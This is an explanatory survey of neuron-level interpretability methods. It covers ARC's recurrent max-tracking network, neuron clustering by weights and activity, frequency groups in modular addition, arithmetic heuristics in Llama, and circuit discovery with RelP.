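A search for pairs by cosine similarity would find neurons 2 and 4 but might misclassify them. Their input weights, including those for both the new number and the old activations, have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so they look like an opposed pair that training left slightly imperfect. But only neuron 4 uses the new number, and "correcting" the pair to remove this difference would destroy the memory.

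### Leaving one number out

A running maximum isn't enough to find the second-largest number. Three more neurons use the pair's memory to work out what the maximum would be if one recent number had never arrived. With rounded weights, their rules are:

new neuron 7 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − new number)

new neuron 6 = ReLU(neuron 2 − new number)

new neuron 1 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − new number)

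Neuron 7 compares the new number with the largest number so far. Neuron 6 does the same but reads only neuron 2, which is one step behind, so its comparison leaves out the number that arrived just before. Neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. All three subtract the new number from the result. Continuing the earlier sequence with a fourth number, 0.4, gives:

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
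|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the third row, neuron 7 exceeds neuron 6 by 0.7 because leaving out 1.2, the number before −0.3, lowers the maximum from 1.2 to 0.5. In the fourth row, neurons 6 and 7 are equal because leaving out −0.3 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 now leaves out 1.2, so adding back the new number, 0.4, to its activation of 0.1 gives 0.5, the second-largest number in the sequence.

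Ablating one neuron in the chain can also disrupt the others. If neuron 4 is set to zero at every step, neuron 2 is always zero, and the rules for neurons 1, 6 and 7 all reduce to ReLU(−new number). These three neurons normally make different comparisons, but after the ablation their activations are identical. Any fall in accuracy would therefore measure the loss of the whole group, not neuron 4's separate contribution.

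ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. Leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, and leaving out any other number doesn't change it. The ten results therefore show where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is. The second-largest could still be in any of the other nine positions, so the network needs more information to produce its answer.

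The hand-built network shows that this method can solve the task, but it is weaker evidence about how the trained network works. The trained network has six fewer neurons, so it can't be a copy of the hand-built one, and ARC has not matched most of the neurons between the two.

### What readers added

ARC invited others to try, and two readers posted substantial analyses in the replies to ARC's *AlgZoo* on the online forum LessWrong. The first reader modelled what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step. The model uses three facts about the sequence so far: the largest number M, the second-largest number S, and how many steps ago the largest arrived, written δ. For each neuron,

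signal received ≈ a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

where a and b are coefficients that depend on δ. The model explains 99.2% of the variance (R² = 0.992), although the figure is closer to 95% on some subsets of the data.

ARC's rounded weights predict a formula of this kind for three of the four neurons. Neuron 6 receives the maximum of all the numbers except the latest. This is S (a = 0, b = 1) if the latest number was the largest, and M (a = 1, b = 0) otherwise. Neuron 1 makes the same switch one step later, and neuron 7 always receives M. The reader started from activations and ARC from weights, so their agreement on these neurons is stronger evidence than either result alone. The result for neuron 8 adds to ARC's account.

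The reader called the model far from complete. It left ten neurons unexamined and did not explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. The reader also only partly understood how the weights produce the fitted coefficients. A replacement test like the one on the subtraction network would show whether the remaining 0.8% matters for the answer.

The second reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. He divided the neurons provisionally into comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons, and set neurons 2, 4 and 9 aside as special cases. Neuron 7 was a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, as ARC's rule predicts. Keane also ablated neurons. He reported that almost every ablation reduced accuracy dramatically, and concluded that the network uses all of its neurons.

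Keane's result fits the predictions for neurons 2 and 4, but it can't confirm them in detail because he gave no figures for individual neurons. The result also makes the five-neuron account look more incomplete than we would guess from counting neurons, because the neurons it leaves out are active.

In his most useful experiment, Keane set every input number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes must therefore involve the other eight numbers, at least in part. On these simplified sequences, he found that the network represents its answer differently depending on which of the two numbers comes first. If the largest comes first, each possible gap between them turns off a different set of comparators. If the second-largest comes first, the largest turns off all the comparators when it arrives.

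According to Keane's later analysis, the activations trace a spiral over time, and the output weights convert position along the spiral into position in the sequence. A correction about a quarter as large separates the largest number from the second-largest. Without it, the network could hardly distinguish a sequence from the same sequence with those two numbers swapped.

Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once we know that, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. But every ordered pair of positions needs its own matrix, and ten positions give 90 pairs. His calculation also takes only the two largest numbers as input. As it stands, it can't account for mistakes that the other eight cause, so it doesn't explain why the accuracy is 95.3% and not 100%.

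Testing every neuron and every pair of neurons in this network would take only 136 ablations. candle-mi, an open-source toolkit for studying neural networks, includes code that sets each neuron, and then each pair, to zero at every step and computes the interaction term. Its developers list the 432-parameter network among the models they have validated the toolkit on, but the ablation code comes without published results.

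The candle-mi toolkit's labels can be misleading. Its documentation interprets a positive interaction score as two neurons that are independently important but whose combined damage reaches a ceiling. However, the derivation for neurons 2 and 4 also gives a positive interaction term, because they depend on each other completely. The score alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the rules for the neurons can.

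### Why ARC does not call this a full explanation

ARC calls its account of the 16-neuron network incomplete for several reasons. The first five neurons were relatively easy to explain because most of their weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so small groups no longer stand out. ARC also rounded the weights without tracking the errors this introduces, and the errors grow as the rules build on one another.

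Such errors can quickly matter in a recurrent network. Suppose, for example, that neuron 2's weight on its own old activation is 0.98 instead of 1. If the maximum is 2 and comes first, its stored value will have fallen to about 1.7 after the tenth step. If the tenth number is 1.8, neuron 4 responds as if it were a new maximum. The rounded rule would describe neuron 2 almost perfectly at each step but still mispredict the network's final maximum.

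ARC's main objection is that nobody has used the account to calculate the network's accuracy. ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its weights rather than from its results on examples. ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The first is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, is to count in bits the lucky-looking facts that must be checked as part of the explanation, then add whatever remains surprising about the accuracy. ARC calls an explanation full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

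The two-neuron network passes both tests. A few calculations predict an error rate that sampling could estimate only with tens of thousands of runs. For surprise accounting, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1. Comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4 bits. Two coincidences of one part in 2¹¹ add 22 bits, for a total of 40. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation, because the near-equality of the coefficients makes the network so accurate.

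Sampling is much harder to beat on the larger network. One run takes 2,880 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which is trivial for a modern computer. Those runs would typically estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An account of five neurons does not provide an accuracy estimate. ARC has posed an open challenge to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To stop a method from succeeding by luck on one network, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions.

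The standard is demanding partly because it covers everything the network does, including its mistakes, so a researcher can't meet it by describing only the five clearest neurons. It also serves a different purpose from most neuron-level models. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because an algorithm will use it to make the estimate. The rules for neurons 2 and 4 fail this standard, but they describe what the neurons compute and let a reader predict the effect of ablating them, while an explanation that yields an accurate estimate of the network's accuracy might do neither.

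The readers' models also fall short because they rely on observed correlations. When Keane described his spiral, someone replied to ask whether he could turn it into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by a researcher at ARC, states more generally that a correlation between two neurons on a sample of inputs is no reason to assume that they are correlated on the rest. On this view, the R² of 0.992 still needs to be explained.

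The challenge still appears to be open. The same post reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons more efficiently than sampling, when the error is averaged over random weights. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and the author writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

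## Grouping neurons by what they compute

When a network spreads one computation over dozens of neurons, no single pair explains it. Researchers need a rule for grouping the neurons, which can use their connection weights, their joint activity, or the parameters of a function fitted to each neuron.

Any of these rules will produce groups, even if the network's neurons have no natural grouping. A common test is to ablate a group and measure how much performance drops, but the drop is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 neurons matter for a task. Fifty neurons picked at random will include about ten of those 20, so ablating them will probably hurt performance even though they have nothing in common. A fair test compares the drop with the drop from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layer, because some layers are more sensitive than others.

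### Clustering the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and an edge joins every two neurons in adjacent layers. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection between them. In a good grouping, the heavy edges lie inside groups and the light ones between them. The measure is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

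n-cut = Σ (weight of the edges leaving group i) / (sum of the degrees of the neurons in group i)

where a neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges. Take neurons A and B in one layer and C and D in the next. The edges A–C and B–D have weight 3, and A–D and B–C have weight 1, so every neuron has degree 4.

| Groups | n-cut |
|---|---|
| A with C, B with D | 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 |
| A with D, B with C | 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5 |
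| A with B, C with D | 8/8 + 8/8 = 2 |

Grouping the neurons by layer, as in the last row, gives the worst possible score because neurons in the same layer have no edges between them.

Finding the best grouping exactly takes too long in a large graph, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
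2. Compute the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each neuron its own entry from each eigenvector, which turns it into a point with k coordinates.
4. Sort the points into k clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around shared centres.

A few large weights among many small ones can lower the n-cut by themselves. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered each shuffled network. Small networks trained with dropout, which silences random neurons during training, often had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles. Large networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection reliably had a lower n-cut than 99 of 100 shuffles, but several smaller convolutional networks did no better than their shuffled versions.

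In another experiment, each picture showed two digits side by side. Some networks had to add the digits and give the last digit of the sum, which lets them process the two halves separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than networks trained on pictures of the same digit twice.

The shuffles show that training arranges the weights in clusters, but they don't show that a cluster has a function. Taking absolute values also discards signs, so a pair of opposed neurons and a pair of duplicates can produce the same graph.

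### Reading groups from the signs of the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies small networks that compute Boolean formulas, whose inputs are all 0 or 1, and looks mainly at the signs of their weights. Under its hypothesis, feature channel coding, each feature has a code, which is a set of neurons that all compute it. For the feature "x₃ and x₆", both inputs have positive weights to every neuron in the code, and each of these neurons computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

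Codes can share neurons. If neurons P and Q form the code for "x₃ and x₆", and Q and R form the code for "x₂ and x₄", then Q computes ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₆ − 1).

| Inputs equal to 1 | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₆ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Q is polysemantic and is active even in the last row, where neither feature is present. The codes are more reliable than Q alone because, in this table, both neurons of a code are active if and only if its feature is present.

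A researcher can find the codes without any data by looking for inputs with positive weights to the same neurons. Adler and colleagues extracted complete codes this way from some small trained networks with one hidden layer. They report that the sign patterns occur much more often than they would by chance. This comparison, like the one with shuffled weights, tests whether the structure exists, not the effect of ablating a code. They also found that accuracy can break down as formulas grow, which they attribute to a limit on how many codes fit into a layer without overlapping too much.

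The method is hard to apply to a language model because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so the signs of the neurons' input weights mean little until someone finds the directions that represent features. Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into a part that decodes features and a part that encodes them again, but their results on this are preliminary.

### Grouping neurons by joint activity

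The clustering procedure can use neurons' joint activity instead of their weights. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran image classifiers on a set of pictures and recorded each neuron's weighted sum before ReLU. They set the strength of the edge between two neurons to the squared rank correlation of these sums. Squaring turns a correlation of −1 into 1, so neurons whose sums move in opposite directions are grouped together.

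Hod and colleagues then tested whether the clusters, however formed, matter to the network. They divided each cluster by layer, ablated each resulting group and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. A meaningless group has a one-in-20 chance of outranking all 19, so a few top-ranked groups could occur by chance. The team therefore combined the ranks of all the groups in a network into a Fisher statistic, which is high when unusually many groups rank near the top. They also measured the groups' average importance.

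| Network | Clustered by | Fisher statistic (0.98 expected by chance) | Average importance (1 = same as random groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | Weights | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| | Activity | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| VGG, small images (CIFAR-10) | Weights | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| | Activity | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| | Activity | 1.89 | 1.13 |

Both methods found more highly important groups than expected by chance. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the average group was less important than a random group. Clustering can therefore help find groups worth studying, but a researcher can't assume that any particular cluster functions as a unit.

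The clusters also didn't specialise in particular classes. In most of the networks, ablating a cluster affected the classes more evenly than ablating random neurons did. But a single synthetic image could often activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons, which suggests that neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. Clustering neurons by their weights worked about as well as clustering them by their activity, even though it requires no images.

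### Seven neurons in GPT-2

Two preprints from 2026 use joint activity to group neurons in a language model. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons. He fitted the best linear approximation to this MLP and used the error at each token to measure how nonlinear the MLP's response was. He then looked for neurons whose activity differed most between the tokens with the smallest and largest errors.

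Seven neurons are active on most tokens that the MLP processes almost linearly, and much less often on other tokens. Neuron 2123 shows the opposite pattern, and how many of the seven are active predicts whether neuron 2123 is active. The last column below shows how perplexity changes when the whole MLP is removed at those tokens.

| How many of the seven are active | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 active | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
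|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

For comparison, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one. Neuron 2123's activity varied by 94.3 percentage points across the eight levels of agreement, while the largest variation in any random group was 53.5 points. An untrained copy of GPT-2 showed no such pattern.

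The same control weakens another result. The paper describes neuron 2123 as 93–98% "mutually exclusive" with each of the seven, meaning that when at least one of the two neurons is active, both are active only 2–7% of the time. However, neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, on 78.3%, so their exclusivity would be about 86% even if neuron 2123 were active only when neuron 2 was. Of the 1,000 random groups, 220 had a higher average exclusivity than the real group.

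One weakness of the control is that Balogh selected the eight neurons from 3,072 because their activity differed so much between the two kinds of token, while the random groups were not selected this way. Repeating the search without these eight neurons would show how good the next-best group is.

Balogh interprets the pattern as routing, in which agreement among the seven neurons means that a token needs little nonlinear processing. The ablations don't show that these neurons control anything. Zeroing neuron 2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh accepts that the neuron indicates the layer's state without causing it. The perplexity figures in the table come from removing all 3,072 neurons, so they show only that agreement among the seven predicts when the MLP matters.

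Balogh's *Darkness Visible* (2026) groups 20 neurons, including neuron 2123, into three tiers. Zeroing the five "core" neurons raises perplexity by 0.2%, zeroing the ten "differentiators" raises it by 1.3%, and zeroing the five "specialists" lowers it by 0.3%. Zeroing all 20 together raises perplexity by 2.1%, which exceeds the 1.2% sum of the separate effects by an interaction term of 0.9 points. The paper reports no ablations of random groups of 5, 10 or 20 neurons, so readers can't tell whether 2.1% is a large effect.

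Both preprints have the same single author and use one model with 124 million parameters and one collection of encyclopedia articles. Their results also conflict. At an activity threshold of 0.1, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports that neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens, while *Darkness Visible* reports 70.9% at that threshold and 11.3% at a threshold of 1.0. The earlier preprint finds similar structures in several other layers, while the later one finds nothing comparable outside the last layer.

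Balogh looked at GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but only at the neurons with the same index numbers. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so the lack of a clear pattern in those neurons doesn't show whether the two models have a similar group of their own.

### Frequency groups in modular addition

The clearest groups come from fitting a function to each neuron and sorting the neurons by the fitted parameters. The standard example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7.

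The network represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. This places the numbers around a circle. To add two numbers, the network combines their waves:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

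The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

A 12-hour clock with k = 1, where each hour is 30 degrees, shows why this takes a group of neurons. One neuron could have activation 1 + cos(wa)cos(wb) and another 1 + sin(wa)sin(wb), where the added 1 keeps the activations from being negative. If their output weights are 1 and −1, their combined output is cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

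| Sum | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 2 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 7 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

All three sums come to 1 o'clock. The two neurons' activations change from row to row, but the difference between them is always cos(30°), or 0.87. Neither neuron computes this term alone. Two more neurons could compute the sine, which is needed to distinguish 1 o'clock from 11 o'clock.

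Nanda and colleagues fitted a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency to each neuron, and assigned the neuron to the frequency that fitted best. In 433 of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and 44 neurons belong to frequency 14.

The researchers formed these groups using only activations, but the weights also support them. The weights from the 44 neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of cos(wc) and sin(wc) terms at frequency 14.

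The network needs several groups because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If we add the scores from all five frequencies with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only 1.4.

Several interventions tested the account:

| Intervention | Loss |
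|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The 433 neurons replaced by their fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms kept | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Activations reduced to the ten directions that carry these terms to the logits | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network has a higher loss than random guessing, which would give about 4.73. Keeping only the terms that are essential according to the account lowers the loss, which suggests that the rest are mostly noise.

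Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 possible frequencies from the logits, one at a time, and found that only the five key frequencies mattered. The other frequencies serve as a control, as random groups do for neurons, because every removal takes out the same number of components. This experiment did not ablate groups of neurons, however. If the account is right, ablating the 44 neurons of frequency 14 would remove that frequency and leave the others intact, whereas ablating 44 random neurons would weaken all five slightly.

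### Clock or pizza?

Two networks can have the same kind of frequency groups and still add in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The one with ordinary attention multiplied the two numbers' waves, as the formula above requires, and the researchers call this the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, so its neurons received only the sum of the two representations:

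cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

The corresponding sum of sines has the same first factor. This factor can be positive or negative for the same answer, so the network needs to ignore its sign, and ReLU neurons can do so by computing absolute values. Geometrically, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and determines which slice of the disc it falls in, hence the name Pizza. The score for an answer c becomes

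|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Two opposed pairs of neurons are enough to approximate the cosine term on the 12-hour clock. One pair computes |cos(wa) + cos(wb)|, the other computes |sin(wa) + sin(wb)|, and the group outputs the first value minus the second. For 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7, the results are 0.37, 1.00 and 1.37. The sign is correct each time, but the size depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 1 + 7, which are on opposite sides of the clock, both sums are zero, so all four neurons output zero.

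With a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still give weak scores. This explains why the constant-attention network was only 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues restricted its inputs to one circle, but 91.4% accurate with three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others that didn't use circles at all.

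*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza groups both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency group would narrow down the possible answers, and only the correct one would satisfy all the groups. This needn't conflict with the distinction between Clock and Pizza, which concerns what happens inside a group.

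*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines the neurons within each group in a two-layer network without attention. Neurons in a group share a frequency but have different phases, so their waves peak at different inputs. The phases are arranged symmetrically, which makes unwanted parts of the neurons' outputs cancel. Removing a single neuron can upset this kind of balance. In the four-neuron example, deleting the neuron that is active when the cosines have a negative sum changes the output for 6 + 7 from 1.37 to −0.5 but does not affect the output for 11 + 2.

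The frequencies also appear outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds them in a recurrent network trained on modular addition, and reports that interventions on the weights confirm that the frequencies are important for accuracy.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models also do ordinary arithmetic, but the groups of neurons they use for it are much less uniform. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used interventions to find the neurons that matter most for the answer. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough. Around 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others.

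The researchers then sorted these neurons by the number patterns they respond to:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. Project its output weights onto the vocabulary to see how much they promote the correct answer to each pair.
3. Multiply the two values to get the neuron's contribution to each correct answer.
4. Compare the prompts with the highest values with the prompts that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is even".
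5. If the overlap exceeds 0.6, add the neuron to that rule's group.

One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and promotes the numbers in that range. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write features that later layers use, rather than promoting answers directly. A neuron can belong to several groups, and the procedure placed 91% of the important neurons in at least one. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. Each heuristic that applies to 226 − 68 makes the answer, 158, only slightly more likely, but together they can produce it.

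To test a group, they zeroed all its neurons and compared accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the group's rule with accuracy on 100 that did not. Accuracy on the matching prompts started at 95% and fell by an average of 29%, while accuracy on the others fell less. It did not fall further on the matching prompts because other heuristics still supported the correct answer and some neurons were inactive on prompts that fit their rule.

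In a second experiment, the researchers took a prompt and ablated neurons from all the groups whose rules the prompt matched. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of random neurons from groups whose rules the prompt did not match. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

This control is stricter than choosing from the whole layer, because the comparison neurons are also important for arithmetic. But the relevant neurons were the best examples of their rules, while the comparison neurons were chosen at random. Many of the comparison neurons were also probably inactive on the prompt, and zeroing an inactive neuron does nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the rules identify which neurons a prompt depends on, but showing that they identify anything more than activity would require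 a comparison with equally active neurons.

The heuristics also partly explain Llama3-8B's mistakes. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The heuristics came from people inspecting activation patterns, so the method can miss patterns nobody thought to look for. All four models studied treat numbers up to some limit as one token, so the method may also give different results for models that split numbers into single digits.

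*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* later fitted periodic formulas to the neurons of GPT-J, one of the four models. The two descriptions overlap, because a neuron with a period of 10 also follows a rule about the last digit. But Nikankin and colleagues see the neurons' combined effect as a collection of separate rules, while the later researchers suspect that the neurons together carry out a trigonometric algorithm like the Clock. Ablating the neurons relevant to a prompt can't show which account is right, because both predict that the model will then get the answer wrong.

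## Tracing circuits from neuron to neuron across layers

A neuron can influence neurons in any later layer, because all of them share the residual stream. The simplest measure of such a link is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights v and the later neuron's input weights w. Suppose the stream has three coordinates. Neuron A, in layer 5, has output weights (2, −1, 0), and neuron B, a ReLU neuron in layer 9, has input weights (1, 0.5, 2). Then

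v · w = 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.5

so each unit of A's activation adds 1.5 to B's weighted sum. If A's activation is 3, it adds 4.5. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so a link to it needs two dot products.

Anyone can compute this number without running the model, but it ignores much of what happens between the two layers.

| What happens | Example | A's effect on B |
|---|---|---|
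| The model rescales the stream before B reads it | It divides every coordinate by 5 | Adds 0.9 instead of 4.5 |
| A neuron in between cancels A's output | A neuron in layer 7 responds to A by writing (−6, 3, 0) | Adds 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
| B stays below its threshold | The rest of B's weighted sum is −10 | None, since B is silent with or without A |
| An attention head moves A's output to another token | The head gives A's token 40% of its attention and turns (2, −1, 0) into (0, 0, 1) | Adds 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4 to B's sum at the other token |

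Attention is the most serious omission when tracing a language model's circuits from neuron to neuron. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a neuron active on "Dallas" can affect the answer only if attention carries its output to the last token.

There are also too many links to study. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which form roughly 102 billion cross-layer pairs, and most of these links are irrelevant to any given prompt. Researchers therefore usually start from a specific behaviour and look for its circuit, the small set of neurons and connections that produce it.

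### Scoring every neuron in one pass

The direct way to find out whether a neuron belongs to a circuit is resampling ablation, with the new activation taken from a contrasting prompt. This takes a separate run for every neuron at every token. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the activation moved slightly:

score = (activation on the prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × gradient

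One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 its output is −0.28, the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is zero. The gradient therefore attributes none of the output to the neurons that produced x, even though setting x to zero would change the output by 0.28.

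*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by computing the gradient in a modified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the prompt, but its backward pass treats some quantities as constants. In the SiLU example, the backward pass holds σ(−1.28) fixed at 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the correct −0.28. The method also freezes the attention weights and the number each normalisation step divides the stream by.

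Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the gate part is 3 and the value part is 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each part by its gradient gives 6 for the gate and 6 for the value. RelP halves both, so the credit adds up to 6.

To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of actually replacing the activations, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradient scores.

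However, freezing excludes any effect a neuron has by changing where an attention head attends. It also excludes an entropy neuron's effect on the model's confidence, because the neuron makes the model less confident by increasing the number that RelP holds constant.

### Faithfulness and completeness

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies RelP to individual neurons. Its main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

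For each of four sentence types, the researchers did the following:

1. Score every neuron at every token on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts.
2. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. Set all other neurons to their average activation.
4. On 40 new pairs, measure m, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

They then compared m for the circuit with m for the full model and for a model in which every neuron is ablated:

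faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the correct verb leads by 5 in the full model and by 1 with every neuron ablated. If it leads by 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If it leads by 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

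Both measures are necessary because networks can contain backups. If two groups of neurons can each produce the right verb alone, a circuit made of only the first group has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the second group still produces the right verb when the first is ablated, which shows that the circuit leaves out the second group.

The formulas average m over all the prompts before dividing, so a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 even if its lead is too large on some prompts and too small on others.

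### About 200 neurons

Earlier circuit studies often used the coordinates of an MLP's output as the neuron-level baseline. When Arora and colleagues compared several kinds of unit, they found that neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller. This is because the output coordinates are nearly arbitrary. A single neuron's output weights are spread over thousands of them, so preserving that neuron's effect can require keeping many coordinates. The highest-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

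How neurons compare with SAE features depends on how researchers compute the scores. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. With this method, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAE features less, slightly improving results for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but not for those trained on the residual stream. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

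Neurons remained competitive with SAEs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Neurons' advantage over MLP outputs also held in Llama when the researchers scored neurons without contrasting prompts, and when they used zero ablation.

The figure of 200 includes a neuron twice if it matters at two tokens. The test also leaves the attention heads intact, since they are not part of these circuits. Setting neurons to their average preserves whatever the prompts have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose between singular and plural, but the model needs many more to produce the sentence.

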